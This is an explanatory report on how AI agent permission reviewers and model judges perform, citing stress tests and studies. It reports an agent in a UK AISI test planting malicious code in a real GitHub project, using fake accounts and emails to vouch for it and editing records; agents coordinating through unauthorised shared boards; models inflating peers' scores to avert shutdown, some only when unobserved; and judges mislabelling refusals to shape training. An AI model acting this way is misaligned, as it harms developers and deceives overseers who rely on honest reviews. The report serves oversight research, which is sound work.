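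The reviewer has good reason to read the agent's explanation. A request to contact an unfamiliar website may look suspicious until the agent explains that the project needs a file from there, and a human approver would ask why the request was needed. However, the reviewer should check the explanation against the tool outputs, and nothing guarantees that it will.

OpenAI illustrates Auto-review with 10,000 actions from its internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Manual approval would have interrupted the user for each of the other 720, but the reviewer approved 713 of them. After the seven denials, the agent found a safer alternative four times and stopped to ask the user three times.

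In a sample from March 2026, Auto-review approved 99.1% of the requests it judged. OpenAI presents this rate as a measure of convenience. It isn't evidence of safety, because a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%. OpenAI compared the decisions with requests that users had approved, but agreement with users is weak evidence of safety if they approved requests without reading them.

OpenAI used synthetic cases to test the reviewer's safety. The reviewer denied 90.3% of those in which the agent overreached by moving data, weakening security or doing something irreversible. This rate isn't directly comparable to the 83% that Anthropic's auto mode caught, because Anthropic used cases from real sessions.

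Reading tool outputs could make Codex's reviewer more vulnerable to prompt injection. Anthropic paid another company, Trajectory Labs, to test such attacks on both products, running each of 72 scenarios ten times. No attack succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But with no reviewer, the rates were 0.09% for the Claude models and 19.03% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the gap between the products therefore came from the agents, and the test can't show which reviewer reads the right material.

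### How much the 17% figure shows

Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the 17% miss rate, which it calls "the honest number", but the rate comes from only 52 cases, about nine of which were missed. If the 52 were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 9% to 30%.

Anthropic took these cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the sample isn't random and omits overreach that nobody noticed. The company also used the cases to tune the first stage, which may make the results look better than they would on new cases.

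In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. One user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Removing the agent's explanation doesn't help here, because the reviewer misinterpreted the user's own words.

Even a reviewer that rarely blocks harmless actions can be wrong in most of its denials if overreaching actions are rare. Suppose 20 of 10,000 reviewed actions are overreaching. At Anthropic's rates, the reviewer would block about 17 of them, along with about 40 harmless actions. Around 70% of its denials would then be mistakes, which is a good reason to let the agent try another approach instead of ending the session.

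### How well people do the same job

Anthropic also commissioned a study of human approvers. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session in a test environment, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran.

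The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The rest can be calculated from Anthropic's figures for the disagreements between the two.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

With these testers and commands, requiring a human's approval as well as auto mode's would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone.

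Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same. The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, although the testers who saw 50 prompts may have differed in other ways from those who saw only a few. Fatigue can't be the whole explanation for the low refusal rates, because 17% is already very low.

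The study probably underestimates how well people protect their own work. The testers had no project to lose, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. An engineer responsible for a company's customer database has more reason to read a command that would delete it. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas a user has an advantage over any reviewer model when a command is ambiguous, because the user knows what they meant. Anthropic published the results while announcing that auto mode would become the default, so it had an interest in the result of the comparison.

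Its data from real use show a similar pattern but are harder to interpret. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and another model graded the harm.

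The evidence against approving requests out of habit is strong, but it doesn't show that auto mode is better than careful review. Anthropic concedes in its earlier account that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action. The company still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### The independent stress test

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the first independent test of auto mode and found far more misses. They wrote 128 requests to cancel jobs, restart services, or delete stored files or old branches (separate lines of work in a code project). Many were vague about what the agent should change. The test environment also contained similar items that the agent was supposed to leave alone, such as another user's job with nearly the same name.

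The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. A second model compared each with a list of permitted targets, and a human check of 50 actions matched the model's results on 44.

| Actions | Unauthorised actions allowed | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 that the reviewer judged | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
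| The 93 file edits that skipped review | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |

The second row is the most worrying because the reviewer blocked about 30% of the unauthorised actions it judged and about 32% of the authorised ones, so its decisions on these requests were no better than chance.

The 81% is compatible with Anthropic's 17% because the two tests measured different things. Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work, where overreach is often easy to spot. Ji and colleagues deliberately tested the boundary of what the user had authorised, where the right and wrong targets look alike.

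They also counted actions that auto mode never reviews. In their environment, the lists of jobs and stored files were kept as files inside the project. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting something, it often edited the list instead, and auto mode treated this as routine coding. This is a gap for projects whose files control live systems, but many projects have no such files.

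### Rules that nobody had written down

A later study, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), explains much of the remaining difference. It used the same 128 requests to test newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and a third agent, Qwen Code. Claude Code's reviewer approved 13 of 24 unauthorised actions (54%), and Codex's approved 78 of 84 (93%).

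The study can't establish that Codex's result was caused by its reviewer reading the agent's explanations, because each reviewer judged its own agent's actions, and the products used different models and sent different kinds of actions for review. The reviewers were also inconsistent. When Yang and colleagues sent the same 24 actions to Claude Code's reviewer three times, it approved 13, 10 and 16 of them.

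More importantly, 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions across the three products broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in any earlier tool output. One user asked the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets. The correct answer allowed only files belonging to that user, but nobody had told the agent or the reviewer this. A cautious reviewer might have asked, but it couldn't have worked out the rule on its own.

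Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating which items the agent could change, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

| Reviewer | Unauthorised actions approved, before and after | Authorised actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |

Using a stronger model helped much less. When Yang and colleagues repeated the original test, Codex's reviewer approved 77 of the 84 unauthorised actions, and a stronger OpenAI model approved 82. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 with a stronger model, but only because that model refused to do the second stage of the review, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. With the stronger model, Claude Code also blocked 134 of 224 authorised actions in another set of tasks, up from 23.

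The study also suggests that tool outputs help a reviewer only when the requests state the rule. In a separate comparison using nine models, adding the outputs to the original requests didn't reduce misses overall, which went from 58% to 62%. When the requests stated the rule, adding the outputs cut misses from 9% to 2%. For example, knowing that Dana owns job 734 helps a reviewer only if the reviewer also knows that the agent may not cancel other people's jobs.

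Tool outputs made a much bigger difference for cancelling jobs by number. Even with the rule stated, reviewers missed 60% of the unauthorised cancellations without the outputs and 4% with them. Anthropic's claim that its reviewer "rarely needs" tool outputs therefore seems too strong for work on shared systems. The study didn't include hostile text in the reviewers' input, so it doesn't measure the risk Anthropic was trying to avoid. A program could reduce that risk by looking up a job's owner and giving the reviewer only that field, much as a test log with fixed fields leaves no room for an agent's text.

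Giving the reviewer more information didn't always stop it from approving unauthorised actions. Codex's reviewer rates both how well the user authorised an action and how risky the action is. In one run with the rules stated, it rated 30 unauthorised actions as poorly authorised but only medium risk, and approved 16 of them. It usually mentioned in its reasons that the action was small or reversible. OpenAI may want some leniency here to avoid needless interruptions, but a user who has written "only my own files" would probably expect the rule to hold for small deletions too.

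Stating the rule also changed what the agents tried to do. When Yang and colleagues reran all 128 tasks with the added sentences, none of the three agents proposed any action the benchmark labelled unauthorised. Much of the apparent failure of review had therefore begun with an incomplete request.

The researchers took their sentences from the benchmark's answers, so every rule was complete and correct. A real user would have to think of the rules in advance and could easily forget one. The user might naturally ask the agent to draft them, since it knows the project, but the agent would then be writing the standard that the reviewer applies to the agent's own requests. The user would have to read that draft more carefully than most people read a permission prompt.

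## The July 2026 incident in which an agent posed as its own reviewers

Claude Code and Codex send an agent's requests to a reviewer that the agent did not create. In July 2026, an agent created its own reviewers during a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced AI models. The agent proposed malicious code to a real software project and used a false account to vouch for the code. A human maintainer refused it, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI published its *Incident Report* and a longer technical report on August 4.

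In the test, agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. AISI ran it 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, an agent went beyond the test and acted on the live internet, and AISI counted 19 such actions.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

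The figure of nine runs comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only by invitation, for defensive security work, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 actions in one long effort.

### How the agent tried to get its code approved

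The project was on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. An outsider can suggest a change to a public project by opening a *pull request*, which shows the proposed code and lets people comment on it. A *maintainer*, who helps look after the project, decides whether to merge the change into the project. Merging is a permission grant, because the new code will then run on the computers of people who install the project. A maintainer with little time may give some weight to a comment from another programmer who has read the code.

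The agent had already failed to solve the challenge by permitted means. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that the agent noticed a machine in the test network contacting GitHub and searched for the project the machine might be downloading from. The project it chose had no connection with the test.

The agent opened a pull request that contained hidden malicious code and described it as a crash fix. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduces the account of what happened next from AISI's technical report. An outsider warned publicly that the pull request contained malware, and the agent denied it. It then planned to comment from a second account a few minutes later, so that the comment would read as "independent feedback rather than coordinated". The second account claimed to have reviewed the code and found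 no malware, and the first account thanked it for "the independent verification".

The agent also emailed both maintainers under invented names, edited its earlier activity to look harmless, and considered returning under a new identity. It left a false automated message telling other AI agents that the change had been approved and was waiting for someone to merge it. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* adds that the agent at one point said the malicious content had been included by accident.

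| What the maintainers could read | Apparent source | Actual source |
|---|---|---|
| The description of the change | A contributor | The agent |
| The favourable review | A second programmer | The agent |
| The emails | Other people | The agent |
| The warning about malware | An outsider | An outsider |

The agent sought approval for its own code indirectly. Neither of its accounts could merge the code, so it tried to control the information the maintainers relied on. Even if the false review convinced nobody that the code was safe, it could make a correct warning look like one side of a disagreement between strangers.

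A member of the public who was suspicious of the code ran it in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment. UK AISI credits this kind of caution with preventing the worst outcomes, but warns that in several cases they were narrowly avoided and that avoiding them depended on human vigilance.

Investigators also could not rely on the public pages, because the agent had edited them. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that the agent had helped create and alter the records that people would use to judge it. AISI had its own transcripts of the 122 runs, with more than 212,000 messages, but these recorded Mythos 5's reasoning only in summaries by a smaller Anthropic model. The Record reports that at one point the summary broke off into a refusal to help with social engineering, then resumed. The refusal left a gap in the record at an important moment,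 and AISI treated it as a sign that the underlying reasoning was deceptive.

### Whether the agent thought the people were real

AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the model companies' filters against hacking, but had not told the agents what was forbidden online. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions ruled out the intended solution, so the agent seemed to have no permitted way to succeed. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute says, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Her point is a good reason not to treat the nine runs as typical of ordinary work, but it explains less well why agents also overstepped in runs where the instructions were correct.

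The agent referred to the people it targeted as "personas", which suggests that it thought they were part of the test. In August, AISI could not tell how strongly the agent believed this. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) later examined the question for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

The researchers started from a summary of the agent's work just before it submitted the malicious code. They replaced misleading words such as "persona", then added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Mythos 5 continued the task from the edited summary in a simulator with no internet access. Separately, the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the attack would harm a real person and whether the test allowed the attack.

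Mythos 5 usually gave the right answers with about four clarifications, but even with all 16 clarifications it continued the attack in all 25 trials. When the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25.

If a grantor had asked this agent whether its plan would hurt anyone, the agent might have answered truthfully and then carried out the plan anyway. An agent's accurate answer about an action is weak evidence of what it will do once it has permission to act.

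When Mythos 5 claimed that the maintainer was simulated, it often gave bad reasons. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, but a human programmer who uses Claude might well have one too. All the clearly invalid reasons that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported the conclusion that let the agent continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training that favours finishing tasks contributes to it, though they had little information about that training.

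The same habit could mislead a reviewer model. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that one of its monitors would probably have missed the behaviour of Mythos 5 in a different incident, because Mythos 5's reasoning made its actions sound acceptable. This finding supports auto mode's practice of withholding the agent's explanations from the reviewer.

In a further test of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved party in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for GPT-6 Astra and 8% or less for each of the other six models. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra also created fake identities. However, it usually concluded that its results were fabricated, which makes its behaviour harder to interpret. The newest Claude models almost never attempted delivery, but they were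 also much more likely to recognise the scenarios as tests of their conduct, so their low rates may not carry over to real work.

AISI designed the original test and Anthropic built the model, so both have a stake in the findings. In October, AISI was sharing the transcripts with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, for an independent review. METR's separate agreement with Anthropic covers incidents in the company's own tests.

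### Agents that used the accounts of earlier agents

One agent in the AISI test left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for using its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. According to The Record, one agent wrote rules for sharing a limited service so that the others would not exhaust it, and asked them to pass on any solutions.

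AISI ran the agents in separate virtual machines, but they could all read and write on GitHub. Parisel's graph links agents through shared places like this.

OpenAI's agents cooperated in a similar way that month. METR (2026) investigated how they used an unauthorised shared message board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, an AI company. OpenAI's researchers said at a conference covered by Scientific American that the company deleted the board and revoked the credentials, but the agents created another board and resumed work.

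An account name therefore doesn't reliably identify who is acting, because an agent can use several accounts and can share an account with other agents. A later run asked to review an earlier run's work would be a separate instance, but it might already have read the earlier run's instructions. Starting a fresh run doesn't make the review independent unless the operator also prevents runs from leaving each other messages.

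AISI has since restricted internet access and added live monitoring of its tests. It had resumed most of its evaluations by the start of October, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

### How few parties have to cooperate

Lawrence Snyder's 1981 paper *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* offers a way to count the parties behind a set of accounts. It shows how to find the smallest number of parties that must cooperate for a right to pass from one of them to another. The take-grant model is a graph of who holds which rights over what. A party with the *take* right over something can copy any right stored there, and a party with the *grant* right can store copies of its own rights there.

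Suppose account C holds a key for publishing a program, and account A wants the key. Two lockers connect A, B and C.

```
C --grant--> locker 2 <--take-- B --grant--> locker 1 <--take-- A
```

C can put a copy of the key in locker 2. B can take that copy and put another copy in locker 1, where A can get it. A can't access locker 2 and C can't access locker 1, so the transfer needs all three.

Snyder's general method uses a second graph that joins two parties whenever one can pass a right to the other without a third party's help. The size of the smallest conspiracy is the number of parties on the shortest path between someone who can supply the right and someone who can deliver it to its destination. Here that path is C, B, A, so the smallest conspiracy has three parties.

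The model treats each party as one decision-maker, so an operator has to merge accounts that share a controller before applying the model to them.

| Who controls the accounts | Parties that must cooperate |
|---|---|
| A different person controls each account | 3 |
| One agent controls A and B, and a person controls C | 2 |
| One agent controls all three | 1 |

In the second row, the agent has to persuade one person instead of two. In the third row, it doesn't have to persuade anyone, although an access log would still show three accounts taking part.

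The false reviewer on GitHub passed on information rather than a right, because it had no rights. In *Conspiracy and Information Flow in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, Bishop (1996) extended the question to information and worked out how many parties must act for it to get from one place to another. The agent and its second account count as one party in that calculation too. But neither calculation can be used to find out who controls an account, which the agent was trying to hide.

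### Two rules for approving an agent's work

A company writing an approval rule has to decide whether an agent and its user count as one party or two. Suppose an employee, Priya, asks an agent to do something that needs a second party's approval, then approves it herself. GitHub and the payments company Stripe treat this case differently.

Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* describes how a business can require approval for refunds, payments and other sensitive actions. Users cannot approve their own requests. An agent connects to Stripe with an *API key*, a secret code that identifies a program, and the business can tag the key as an agent's. By default, six kinds of action, including refunds, payouts and outbound payments, need a person's approval when requested with a tagged key. The business can change or delete these defaults.

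An account with only one user normally can't have two-party approval. Stripe makes an exception for tagged keys. It calls such a key "an independent actor from the administrator of the account", so it would count Priya and her agent as two parties.

That rule makes sense if the danger is the agent. If the agent requests a refund of $5,000 instead of $50, Priya can stop it, provided she reads the request. The rule does little to stop Priya herself from telling the agent to request a refund for a friend and then approving it. A business worried about that can designate a reviewer who doesn't direct the agent.

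If Priya asks Copilot, GitHub's coding agent, to write a change, she may approve the pull request, but her approval does not count toward the number that the project requires. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* states that another reviewer must approve it. Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks* says the rule is meant to ensure an independent review, but it also says the requester cannot approve the pull request at all. Without the rule, Priya could meet a one-approval requirement alone by having Copilot write the code.

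| | Stripe | GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| Priya and her agent | Two parties | One party |
| What the rule stops | The agent moving money alone | Priya using Copilot to get round a required review |
| What it can miss | Priya directing the agent and approving the result | Priya approving from a second account |
| | An agent using an untagged key | Changes to projects that require no approvals |

GitHub's rule is safer when the second approval is supposed to check the person as well as the software. Priya did not write the code, so she may notice mistakes in it, but she asked for the change and probably wants it to go through. The 1987 workshop on record-keeping called for separate parties to have conflicting motives, but Priya's goal is nearly the same as the agent's.

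Both companies still rely on accounts to identify people. Stripe limits this problem by letting a business name its reviewers in advance from its own team, so endorsements from strangers have no formal weight, however many there are. The business can also require approval before anyone invites a new administrator or changes an approval rule, which makes it harder for an agent to add its own reviewer. But the agent can attach a reason to a Stripe request, so the reviewer may still rely on the agent's explanation of why a customer is owed money.

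In August 2026, GitHub (2026) extended its automatic code review to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot's own agent. Days later, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that projects could let Copilot's approval count toward the required number. The setting is off by default, and any new change to the code cancels the approval. A project that uses both features has to decide whether Copilot's approval should count for code that Copilot wrote. Even if the writer and reviewer are separate instances, they could share a bias or miss the same faults.

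## Experiments on models that judge copies of themselves and other models

Even with its own account and instructions, a second instance of a model could fail as an independent reviewer in three ways. It may favour work because the same model produced it, which researchers call *self-preference*. It may judge fairly but overlook the same faults that the first instance missed. Or it may give a false verdict to protect the other model from the consequences of an honest one. The remedy depends on the cause, since hiding the author's name might prevent favouritism but won't help a reviewer recognise faults it would otherwise miss.

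### Favouring its own work

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) describes an early test in which GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarised news articles. Each model then compared its own summary with one by another model or a person, without being told who wrote either. All three tended to prefer their own, and GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time. The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. The better a version became at this, the more it favoured its own summaries.

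These models are long obsolete, and their judgments were inconsistent. When the researchers swapped the order of the two summaries, GPT-4 reversed its preference in 25% of cases and Llama 2 in 89%. Later researchers have also questioned how much of the effect is favouritism.

A model may prefer its own answer because the answer is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that this explains much of the preference in capable models. However, models still showed a harmful preference for their own worse answers when they had got the question wrong. Stronger models made fewer of these errors, but were more likely to prefer their own answer when they did. Reasoning at length before judging reduced this harmful preference.

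Even that remainder may have little to do with authorship, since a model that can't solve a problem will also struggle to find the errors in another model's solution. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) attributes roughly 90% of measured self-preference to this kind of uncertainty.

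Chae and colleagues ran their own test on ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. To remove the influence of writing style, they had each model pick 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200. The models then scored their own and one another's selections, with names removed. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher scores on average. But this preference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the quality of each selection and the harshness of each judge, and excluded two models that gave nearly everything the same score.

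A preference returned when the prompt said who had made the selection. Judges scored a selection about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale when the prompt called it "your own" than when the prompt attributed it to another language model. This happened whether or not the label was true.

A model that has just done the work gets a much stronger cue from the conversation itself. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to judge code and other actions in two settings. In one, a user submitted the action in a new conversation. In the other, the action appeared as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asked how safe or correct it was.

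The models were more lenient when the work appeared as their own action than when they judged it in a new conversation, especially if the work was bad and they really had produced it. In one test, a model was five times as likely to approve a code change corrupted by a prompt injection when the change appeared as its own. In another, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action.

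Khullar and colleagues also measured how well the ratings separated working patches from patches with known faults. A judge with a fresh context ranked a working patch above a faulty one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the model rated its own patch in answer to a follow-up question, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in the same reply. The drop did not appear when the judge rated another model's patches in the same formats, so an operator who tests a self-reviewing agent only on other models' code could miss the problem.

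Stating that the model had written the patch usually changed the rating by less than half a point out of ten when the statement was used alone. Chae and colleagues also found a small shift from labelling, 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. Both studies suggest that a label matters a little, and Khullar's team found that the surrounding conversation matters much more.

Auto mode and Auto-review should largely avoid this bias because they use a separate model call. An operator who asks the working agent "was that safe?" at the end of a task is more likely to get a biased answer. This approach is tempting because it is easy to build and can reuse computation the agent has already done.

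### Making the same mistakes

A fresh context does not give the reviewer any new knowledge. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often different models make the same mistake. They used two public collections of multiple-choice answers and looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong.

| Collection | Models | Questions | Pair gave the same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
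|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The researchers also had 20 models rate how well 1,800 pairs of CVs and job descriptions matched, and compared some of the ratings with human ones. The models' errors overlapped here too. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, but so did accurate models from different companies. More accurate models may therefore make fewer mistakes but have a larger proportion of them in common.

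A model that grades other models will accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, particularly models from the judge's own company.

The 60% figure can't go straight into a calculation about permission grants. A multiple-choice question has several wrong answers, while a reviewer can get a bad request wrong only by approving it. The operator needs to know how often both reviewers approve the same bad request:

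P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

Here *p* is the share of bad requests that each reviewer misses, assuming the two are equally good, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their misses. ρ is 0 if a miss by one reviewer doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other, and 1 if they always miss the same requests. The first term, p², is the share that two independent reviewers would both miss. The second term, ρp(1 − p), is the extra share that both miss because their misses are correlated. It is the covariance of their results when a miss counts as 1 and a catch as 0, since each result then has variance p(1 − p).

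Suppose each of two reviewers misses 10% of bad requests. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of bad requests. If their misses have a correlation of 0.6, both miss 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 6.4%.

| Correlation of misses | Bad requests that both approve, of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.16 | 24 |
| 0.39 | 45 |
| 0.60 | 64 |
| 1 | 100 |

Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of the permission requests that should be denied. Given 1,000 such requests, the first reviewer alone would approve 100. If the second reviewer's errors were independent of the first's, it would catch 90 of those, but at a correlation of 0.6 it catches only 36. The pair therefore approves 64, while a single reviewer that missed only 5% would approve 50.

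The second reviewer also blocks some legitimate work. If each reviewer denies 5% of good requests and both must approve, two independent reviewers would deny 9.75%. With a correlation of 0.6, they would deny 6.9%, because their false alarms overlap as well. A correlated second reviewer therefore adds less protection than an independent one would, but it also blocks fewer good requests.

The three middle values in the table come from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which measured this correlation for nine models from seven families. On 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation between pairs of models ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 and averaged 0.39. At that average, nine judges carry about as much information as 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single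 judge. On two other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel.

Some of the sentences were ambiguous, and Kohli counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority answer from 100 people. When models gave the same answer and it was marked wrong, they may therefore have shared a reasonable reading rather than a mistake. But even on questions where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine judges were worth only about 2.7 independent votes.

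*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same pattern in a more practical subject. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%, even though at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. An operator could let any single reviewer block a request, so that one objection would count even when the other reviewers approve, but this would cause more false alarms.

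None of these studies directly measured the overlap between two instances of one model. It would probably be greater than the overlap between two different models, but it would not be complete, since Claude Code's reviewer gave varying verdicts when Yang and colleagues sent it the same actions repeatedly.

### Protecting another model

In spring 2026, computer scientists at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz reported that models would falsify another model's results to keep it running. Their paper, *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, covers eight models: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Pro, OpenAI's GPT 5.2, and three Chinese models (DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7).

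In the scoring tests, a model working for a fictional company assessed another AI agent, its "peer". In one task, it scored 20 of the peer's answers against a benchmark. The company would retire the peer if it scored below a threshold, and the researchers chose answers bad enough that an honest score would fall below it. In another task, the model graded a year of financial results. The results showed steady losses, which called for a C, the grade that meant shutdown. The model learned from company files, its instructions or its stored memory how well it had worked with the peer before, but nobody asked it to protect the peer.

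Some models inflated the scores anyway. Kahn (2026) describes in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* how Gemini 3 Pro invented technical reasons for marking wrong answers as right, after working out that this would lift the peer over the threshold. Some models adjusted the scores only when they thought nobody was watching.

The figures that drew most attention, such as 99.7% and 97%, measure behaviour other than falsifying scores. All eight models protected a peer in some way, but not necessarily by inflating its scores. Claude Haiku 4.5, for instance, sometimes openly refused a task that would get a peer shut down. An open refusal is much less dangerous to a grantor than a false score, because the grantor can see it.

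Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that her team did not know why the models did this. The models may have been playing a role, copying patterns from their training data, or applying a lesson about avoiding harm too broadly. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), the researchers' newsletter, uses "peer-preservation" only as a label for the behaviour and does not claim that the models had real intentions.

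A replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, tested five of the models and mostly found an effect in the same direction, with more protection for peers that had been cooperative. The size of the effect was less consistent. Across the behaviours tested, the rates for GPT 5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the published ones, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. When the original team reran Gemini 3 Flash, their results also differed from the published ones. Both teams used another model, GPT-4.1-mini, to extract the scores from the transcripts, though the replicators checked 50 transcripts by hand.

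The replication also replaced the peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The four models in that test protected the human about as much as they protected the AI. This makes loyalty among AIs an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't make the scores more reliable.

In these scenarios, the judge knew what a low score would lead to. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested how much that knowledge matters. They gave judges 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused, on ethical grounds, an instruction such as helping with mass surveillance. The judge only had to say whether the model had followed the instruction, and the correct answer was always no.

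In one version, the prompt included a warning that transcripts with this answer would help train future models not to refuse. Five Claude judges given this prompt answered wrongly in 62% to 86% of calls. Claude Mythos Preview was wrong 86% of the time with the warning, 28% without it, and 17% when told instead that training would discourage obedience and strengthen refusals. The transcripts were the same each time, so the judges were responding to the stated use of their answers.

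Judges from other companies gave the wrong answer in 1% to 14% of calls that included the warning. Lynch and colleagues chose refusals that Claude models tend to approve of, so this result doesn't show that the other companies' judges are more honest in general. An ordinary request for database access might not give a judge a similar reason to lie.

A stricter definition of "followed the instruction" cut Mythos Preview's error rate from 86% to 7%, mainly because it then often declined to answer. In a longer test, an auditing agent wrote a report before giving its verdict. In its report, one Claude Opus 4.6 auditor accurately described how the other model had refused, but it then labelled that model compliant, which would have misled a grantor who read only the label.

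These judges had no contact with the models they favoured, unlike the agents in July that reused one another's accounts. Khullar and colleagues call the leniency in their own tests "collusion-like" because a model that excuses its own work can have the same effect as two models conspiring. An operator who finds no sign that models conspired therefore can't assume that the review was independent.

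### Which remedies have evidence behind them

In this table, "untested" means that none of these experiments tried the remedy against that problem.

| Remedy | Favouring its own work | Making the same mistakes | Protecting another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different model family | Usually helps a lot | Helps little | Unclear |
| Different context | Helps a lot | Rewording the task made no difference | Omitting the consequences helped |
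| Hidden authorship | Mixed results | No reason to expect help | Untested |
| Random assignment | Untested | Helped little in a simulation | Untested |
| Human spot checks | Untested | Promising, but indirect evidence | Untested |

Choosing a reviewer model from another company is the most obvious remedy, and it mostly removed the bias that Khullar and colleagues measured. It reduces shared mistakes much less. In Kohli's panel, the correlation between models' errors averaged 0.44 within the same family and 0.39 across families, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. An operator would do better to measure the overlap between two particular models' errors than to rely on the models coming from different companies.

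A fresh context is easy to provide and well supported as a remedy for self-preference. Given the mislabelling results, not telling the reviewer how its verdict will be used also seems sensible, though it may guess. Neither step gives the reviewer knowledge it lacks, and asking for more reasoning isn't a dependable substitute for that knowledge. In Kohli's tests, step-by-step reasoning by the judges raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

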